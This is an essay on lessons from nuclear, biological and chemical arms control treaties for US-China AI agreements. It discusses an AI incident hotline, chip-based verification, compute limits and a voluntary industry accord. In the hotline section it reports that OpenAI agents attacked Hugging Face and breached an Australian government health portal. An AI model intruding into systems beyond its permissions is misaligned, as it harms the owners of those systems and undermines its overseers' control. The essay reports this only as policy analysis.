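| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites and other national intelligence | It lasted 30 years, with one serious Soviet breach, until the United States withdrew |
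| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | Declarations and international inspections | Members destroyed all the stocks they had declared, but Syria went on using chemical weapons |
| New START (2010) | Long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites, exchanges of data and up to 18 inspections a year | Both sides met the limits by 2018, but inspections stopped in 2020 and the treaty expired in 2026 |

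Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to control nuclear weapons to the United Nations in June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. An international authority would control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were settled.

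Either order of inspection and disarmament would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs. The Soviet Union also had reason to think the American plan would preserve an American advantage, because American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb if it collapsed.

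The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was much less ambitious. It let each side defend only two sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Limiting defences preserved each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Each could watch for violations by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983, the United States spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, because it wanted defences against states such as North Korea.

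The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union built a network of biological weapons laboratories and factories, many disguised as civilian institutes, that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments learned much more about the programme when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

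Members of the convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials said it would fail to catch cheats and would endanger companies' secrets and biological defence work. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they thought the inspections would expose too much about compliant members without revealing enough about violators.

The Chemical Weapons Convention partly solves this problem through "managed access", which lets a state cover sensitive equipment while inspectors check for banned activity. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. But inspectors can verify only what a state shows them. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and international investigators later found that its air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine. Any member can demand a short-notice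 inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none ever has.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules. American inspectors could pick a Russian missile and count the warheads on it, while the Russians kept the warheads under covers that hid their design. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits.

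In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, but there was no formal agreement to do so when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. No treaty now limits the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way meeting. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), they agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

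### Which conditions recur?

The limits that lasted longest covered things that were slow to build and hard to hide. A defence against a large missile attack needs enormous radars, which take years to build, so the United States had years to respond to the Soviet one near Krasnoyarsk. Biological weapons are harder to limit because a factory for them can look like a vaccine factory.

Cheating also mattered less where each side kept a large arsenal. Fifty hidden warheads would have added about 3 per cent to the number New START allowed each side. If every country had given up nuclear weapons under the Baruch Plan, a country that hid fifty would have had a monopoly. This may be why rivals have found it easier to limit nuclear weapons than to abolish them.

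When states agreed to abolish a whole class of weapon, many of them had already decided they could do without it. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. The Soviet Union, which still saw a use for such weapons, signed the convention but violated it.

Timing matters too. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences when both had large nuclear forces, so neither had to accept permanent inferiority. In 1946, by contrast, only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union was trying to get it.

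Five famous cases can't show how much any of these conditions contributed. Treaties may succeed mainly because states sign them when they already want to stop. An agreement that meets these conditions can also still end if its parties' aims change. The United States openly withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia suspended New START because of the war in Ukraine. Neither acted because it had caught the other cheating.

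### What the United States and China agreed about AI

When Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The arrangement does not restrict what either country can build, and War on the Rocks (2026) points out that it has no means of enforcement or verification.

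ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI", while the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said both leaders had agreed on Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

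The two governments also emphasise different aims. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said in November that they should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Chinese statements give more weight to keeping AI under human control and preventing its misuse. China's commerce ministry said the first round, held shortly before the September summit, was part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

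Neither text defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash would count as one. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

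Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump, who had previously rejected new rules on AI, said the two of them would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ reports that he gave no details. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks, but does not mention guardrails.

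Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would extend a 2024 understanding between the two countries that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. However, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the Shenzhen talks included the new agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how it would work. Compliance would be difficult to check, because a human who approves every recommendation in two seconds would still count as involved.

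So the leaders did discuss AI in November. The Taiwanese newspaper group UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China-US AI dialogue takes the stage") that officials would hold the next round of the dialogue on 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place.

### Is an AI hotline worth having?

The best argument for the channel is that rivals have used such arrangements before, in relationships at least as hostile. War on the Rocks calls them confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals' behaviour easier to understand. During the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, the United States and the Soviet Union used the hotline they had set up after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972, they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships. Even a breach of such rules can be useful, because it warns the other side early that something has changed.

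AI creates new opportunities for misunderstanding. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

A phone call would not be enough to show that an attack by AI agents was an accident. Suppose American officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that an attack by Chinese agents was deliberate. If China would call it an accident either way, a call saying so leaves the estimate at 20 per cent. Now suppose China also sends convincing records of what the agents did. If it could always produce such records after a real accident, but could fake them only half the time after a deliberate attack, the estimate falls to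 11 per cent.

Those records might also reveal how a company's most advanced system works, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies to a hotline as well as to inspections. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. He added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, since a government can't warn its rival about an incident it hasn't heard about.

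Critics of confidence-building can also cite failures. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised to share with other European states. Hotlines also work only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The two militaries have since resumed contact, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they met in November to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

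Talks can also replace harder decisions. By Kydd's reasoning, joining a dialogue does not show that a state is benign, because joining is so easy that a state set on winning the race by any means would do it too. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the move.

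Chinese critics object mainly to what they think the United States wants from the talks. In a Global Times opinion article, the director of a cyberspace research institute at Fudan University argues that American leaders treat any narrowing of their lead as a threat, so they could use the language of arms control to disguise limits that bind only China and make the present gap permanent. The director notes that the US government was ordering civilian agencies to remove software made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, while a former US Treasury secretary was in Shanghai calling for the two countries to learn from Cold War arms control.

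The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan, and Fearon expects this kind of dispute over terms when an agreement might last. If the United States and China both stopped where they are, the United States would stay ahead. The suspicion is easy to understand, since Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

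But the Fudan article also supports cooperation on incident reports, emergency communication, human control over critical systems and tests for agents that exceed their permissions. In University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du similarly argue that the United States has its own reasons to help contain AI-enabled cyber incidents, even if it neither trusts China nor slows down. Such measures avoid the dispute over who should be ahead. They might prevent an accidental war, and that seems worth the small sacrifices they require, but they would do little about a race that both sides enter deliberately.

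### Could anyone check a limit on AI?

To slow the race, the United States and China would need limits that each could check the other was keeping. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp increase in how much AI research AI systems do on their own, and on which work would stop when the signs appeared. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim would be to make cheating detectable, with consequences bad enough that each country would do better by complying, which is the condition for a self-enforcing agreement.

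Most proposals focus on chips, because developers train the most capable models on many thousands of them and only a few companies can make the best ones. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a system in which each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the records on them came from permitted training runs.

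Inspectors could check a small sample of chips. If a developer used 1 per cent of its chips for a secret project, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those chips. But they can sample only the chips they know about, so a treaty would also need a register of chips, starting at the factories that make them.

Location checks could support such a register. A chip could answer a signal from a server whose position is known. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. This would help show that a chip had not crossed an ocean, but it would not show what the chip was doing.

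*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND (2025), gives a more detailed assessment. It describes six largely independent methods, so a cheat who defeated one might still be caught by another. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI work, but that engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the tools. The letter calling for such tools in September 2026 suggests that they are still not ready.

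Each method also has to be acceptable to the side being monitored. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, over fears that one of its chips could be secretly tracked or switched off. Security features designed in one country may look like sabotage tools to the other. These features also wouldn't cover chips made elsewhere. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy as China develops its own.

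Separate devices that both countries had helped to design might be easier to accept. They would ideally confirm that a training run stayed within the limits without revealing the model, much as the covers on Russian warheads let American inspectors count them without seeing their design. But a mistake would be more serious with a model, because someone who copied its files would have the model itself, whereas an inspector who saw a warhead's shape would not have the warhead.

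A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as software improves. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Suppose a banned training run would take three months on 100,000 chips. A state that had hidden 10,000 chips would need 30 months, which gives inspectors a good chance to find them. Two years later, if the halving continued at that pace, the same 10,000 chips could train an equally capable model in under four months. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more ordinary companies under inspection.

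Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) gives a more general reason for doubt. It finds that states struggle to control a technology if its military and civilian versions look alike and it is widespread in the economy. Inspectors then have to look closely at a great many places, which exposes too much about the state being inspected. AI has both features. Huge training runs are a partial exception, because they take place in a small number of enormous buildings that satellites can already see. A limit on the largest runs therefore looks feasible after some years of engineering, but a ban on automated AI research looks much harder to check, because that research could consist of many small experiments.

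### The White House accord

Agreements among companies in one country should be easier, because their government can punish those who break them. But the accord that Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026 is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*). It covers internal safety controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

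The accord could still change some incentives, because a company that ignored its auditor would risk its reputation and perhaps stricter laws. But an auditor who reports to one company's board tells its competitors nothing, and good controls do not oblige a company to slow down when a rival is about to overtake it.

Earlier promises give some idea of what to expect. Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and others joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. The average for protecting models from theft was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly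 on security, where secrecy can be sensible.
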